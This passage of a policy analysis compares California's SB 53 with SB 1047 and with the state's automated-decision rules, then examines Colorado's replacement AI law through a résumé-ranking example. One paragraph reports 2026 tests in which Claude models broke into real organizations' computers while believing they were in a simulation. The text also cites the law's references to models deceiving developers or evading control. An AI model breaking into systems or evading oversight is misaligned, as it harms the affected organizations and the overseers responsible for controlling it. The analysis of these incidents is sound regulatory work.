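| Civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

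As the last row shows, a small frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general would have to find a penalty in another statute.

The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". The law firm ZwillGen listed the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down and fines based on the cost of compute. SB 53 also does not ban releasing a dangerous model. A large developer decides for itself what level of risk is too high and must then follow the framework it publishes.

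SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than SB 1047. It addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. SB 53 drops SB 1047's fallback category of other harms of comparable severity. If a frontier model misjudged electricity demand and caused a $600 million blackout, the incident would not qualify, because the damage is below the threshold and the error is not one of the listed behaviors.

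The incidents of 2026, in which models entered real organizations' computers during tests, show how little a developer may have to report. California's SB 53 was already in force, but a "critical safety incident" under that law generally requires an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into a company's systems injures nobody by itself, and the Claude models in Anthropic's tests wrongly believed they were in a simulation. SB 53's reporting duty therefore probably did not apply to those tests. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could at least have argued that the incidents were reportable.

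### Which of Newsom's objections SB 53 met

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the experts' report a "roadmap" and wrote that the new law built on it. This answers his complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, at least on his own terms, since he had commissioned the report and accepted its findings. His office said the report rested on "an empirical, science-based analysis" of frontier models. On coverage, though, the law does not closely follow the report. The working group had advised against relying on compute alone, which SB 53 uses to identify frontier models, and had been wary of generic company-level measures, which the law uses to identify large developers.

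SB 53 goes some way toward the adaptable law Governor Newsom had asked for. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer, which are roughly the working group's practical criteria. The department can only advise, whereas SB 1047's agency could have changed the compute thresholds itself. But the department can recommend a wider range of changes, such as a lower threshold or a test of what models can do, and no fixed cost condition would limit them.

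The small-model objection still applies in full. The legislature conceded in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. Developers are only "encouraged" to report incidents that involve smaller models. Newsom didn't mention small models in his signing message.

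SB 53 does not mention high-risk environments, critical decisions or sensitive data, so it treats a frontier model that writes birthday poems the same way as one that recommends loan refusals. Newsom had complained about this in SB 1047, but his new concern was the federal government. The law lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and Newsom asked legislators to align the law with any future national standards that matched its protections.

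Newsom signed a bill that had the same compute threshold and no cost test, and that resolved neither of his two objections about coverage. The burden on developers had changed most. It is hard to believe that either objection was a condition for his signature.

Other states followed California's approach. MultiState (2025) noted soon after the signing that SB 53 was unusual because it regulated the developers of models rather than the businesses that use AI tools. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's signature, has since become law, as has Illinois's SB 315. Both take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under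 SB 1047.

### California's separate rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency issued the use-based rules that businesses in the state must follow from January 2027. The rules cover a tool only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The agency defines this as using the tool's output without a human who knows how to interpret it, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently.

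A hiring tool would therefore fall outside California's rules if a recruiter reads both the scores and the résumés, understands what the scores mean and feels free to ignore them. In that respect, California's rules are closer to Europe's data protection law, which focuses on decisions that software makes alone, than to Colorado's law. Colorado's law also applies to several kinds of data that are exempt from California's rules, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

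With SB 53 and the privacy rules, California regulates both frontier models and consequential uses, as the EU does. But the EU put both in one act, while California's two sets of rules have different authors and are not connected. Neither set yet covers a small model that helps run a power grid, though the EU act could.

### How Colorado came to replace its law

When Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, he objected in his signing statement that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to reconsider this before the law took effect. In June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published a letter promising revisions. They wanted to focus more on the developers of high-risk systems than on the small companies that use them, and to rely less on advance disclosures and more on enforcement after the fact.

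Agreeing on a text took much longer. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts spanned two years and three legislative sessions. One attempt, SB 25B-004, only delayed the start of the duties to June 30, 2026. Legislators agreed on SB 26-189 in May 2026, the month after xAI sued.

The result addresses Polis's original objection better than it follows the letter. The duty to take reasonable care against discrimination is gone, so the state's AI law no longer judges businesses by unintended results. But most of the remaining duties are disclosure requirements for deployers, including small ones.

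The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not repeal the 2024 provisions until January 1, 2027, six months after they were due to start. On the text alone, the old duties applied in between. The court's April order at least kept the state from enforcing them while xAI's request for an injunction was pending, and GLACIS (2026), a compliance guide, treats them as never having taken effect. The repeal will remove the text that xAI challenged, although Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that the suit could still delay its replacement.

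### The old and new definitions compared

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output about a person |
| Influence on the decision | The output assists the decision and could change the outcome | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
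| Worse prices or terms | Count if the effect is material | Count if they are likely to limit or fundamentally change access |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care, impact assessments, risk programs | Existing anti-discrimination law only |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |

The definition of the technology is wider than before because it doesn't require the software to infer anything. It can cover a points system a landlord made up as well as a formula a program fitted to old records. A landlord who keeps the points system in an ordinary spreadsheet and works through it by hand is still exempt, because the law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning.

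The influence test is narrower, though it's hard to say by how much. The output must now actually affect the outcome, which sounds like the change BSA wanted. But the new law adds that an output can do this by ranking, scoring or classifying people, or by otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. Under that wording, a score that shapes the process may be enough. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

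Several of the listed areas are now narrower. Employment now means work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out most freelance and gig work. Housing means leasing or buying a home in Colorado. Charging one borrower a slightly higher interest rate than another is probably no longer a consequential decision, unless the difference is likely to keep the borrower from taking the loan. Advertising is excluded, so the law does not cover an algorithm that shows warehouse jobs mostly to men.

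One exemption widened and another narrowed. Hospitals and other organizations under the federal health privacy law are now largely exempt, except as employers and when they use ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance. The exemption for insurers, which in 2024 seemed to cover everything they did, now covers only the practice of insurance, so an insurer that ranks its own job applicants has the same duties as any other employer.

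Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programs, which Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists among the most controversial parts of the old law. It also drops the duty to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. The general duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI is gone too, but a separate law, HB 26-1263, requires operators of conversational AI services to do so from January 2027. Claimants can still sue developers and deployers under existing anti-discrimination law. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, and a developer generally can't shift its share to a deployer by contract.

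### General-purpose tools

Colorado's 2024 law left it unclear whether an AI company had duties when a recruiter used its chatbot to choose job applicants. SB 26-189 largely settles this in the company's favor. A developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed its technology to influence consequential decisions. A company that makes a component, such as a language model, is not a developer if someone builds it into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge.

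The law excludes a chatbot from the definition of ADMT if an acceptable use policy prohibits people from using its output in consequential decisions and the chatbot is not marketed, configured or "intended by a person" for such use. For example, a hotel's recruiter might break the chatbot's terms by using it to rank 300 applicants. If "a person" means only the AI company, the hotel has not used ADMT and has no duties to the applicants under the law. If the phrase includes the recruiter, who intends to use the chatbot for hiring, the exclusion does not apply and the hotel is a deployer. The second reading makes much more sense, since the first would reward businesses for ignoring the terms they had agreed to.

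The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a software firm that builds a hiring tool on a language model to collect the model developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to customers. But a developer that never offered its model for hiring decisions has no duty to write that documentation.

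### The résumé-ranking tool under the new law

The Denver hotel that scores 300 applicants and interviews ten is still a deployer, and the software firm still a developer. The tool processes personal data, the job would create an employer-employee relationship, and scoring is one of the law's examples of affecting an outcome.

The hotel must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and can do so with a prominent notice on its careers page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to correct wrong data and request a human review. Under the draft rules, the hotel would also have to give the main reasons for the rejection, disclose the applicant's score if it was one of them, and send the message through two channels if it has them, so 290 rejections could mean 580 messages. A hotel that can't explain how the tool influenced the decision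 would be in violation, which may be a serious problem if the tool is a language model whose scores nobody can explain.

Human review is now defined as review by someone with training and authority who looks at the primary evidence and does not simply default to the score. But the hotel has to offer a review only where this is "commercially reasonable", and nothing requires it to choose someone other than the original recruiter.

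The new definition of a consumer makes it unclear how many people the hotel owes these things. The 2024 law did not count the 60 applicants from other states. The new definition includes job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. The second phrase seems to cover the 60, although that reading makes the first phrase largely redundant.

The hotel no longer has to look for discrimination. If it interviewed seven men and three women from equal numbers of applicants, it would probably have noticed the gap in the yearly check under the 2024 law. Under the new law, each rejected woman learns her own score and the reasons for it, so she can find an error in her own file. But she can hardly detect a pattern from that alone, and nobody has to compare the women's results with the men's.

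Small changes in the facts also matter more than they did before. If the tool only condenses each résumé to five lines, the new exclusions for summarizing information probably take the hotel outside the law, even if the recruiter reads nothing else.

### The dispute over "materially influence"

If the recruiter reads the scores but insists they carried no weight, the new law by itself is no easier to apply than the old one. The attorney general's August draft tried to solve this with a presumption, which the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The state would presume that a score or ranking had materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person in question, the decision-maker saw it or saw data it had screened, and it was consistent with the outcome. The business could then try to prove otherwise.

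The presumption is very easy to trigger when most applicants are rejected. If the recruiter glances at the scores and then picks ten people at random, about 280 of the 290 applicants outside the top ten will still be rejected, consistent with their scores. The outcome of a dispute therefore depends largely on what a business must show to rebut the presumption. The draft offered two alternative standards. According to Byte Back, they differ mainly in how they assess whether the human's judgment was independent, and the second would make it easier for businesses to argue that their existing tools fall outside the law.

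Business groups wanted a higher threshold. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objected that "non-de minimis", the law's phrase for more than minimal, is a much lower standard than California's. A company that operates in both states would have to treat the same tool differently in each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warned that the draft could cover ordinary business activity that legislators had not meant to regulate. These are fair complaints about cost, particularly for small employers, who no longer have an exemption. But the statute itself sets the low threshold, and rules that adopted California's standard would be hard to reconcile with it.

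The argument on the consumers' side is that a higher bar would let employers decide the law doesn't cover them, as some may have done under New York City's law. In an example in Colorado's draft, an employer is covered when it gives a tool's score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. New York City's law would not cover that employer, because the tool's score doesn't outweigh everything else. A presumption also helps consumers because only the employer has evidence of how its recruiters work, and the attorney general has little money to look for it. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to carry out the act in its first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

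The department planned to circulate a second draft by September 23 and kept comments open until a hearing on October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). The attorney general must adopt rules on explaining adverse decisions and on consumers' rights by January 1, but the act leaves it optional to define "materially influence." If the final rules don't define it, each business will have to decide for itself whether a score was more than a minimal factor in a decision.
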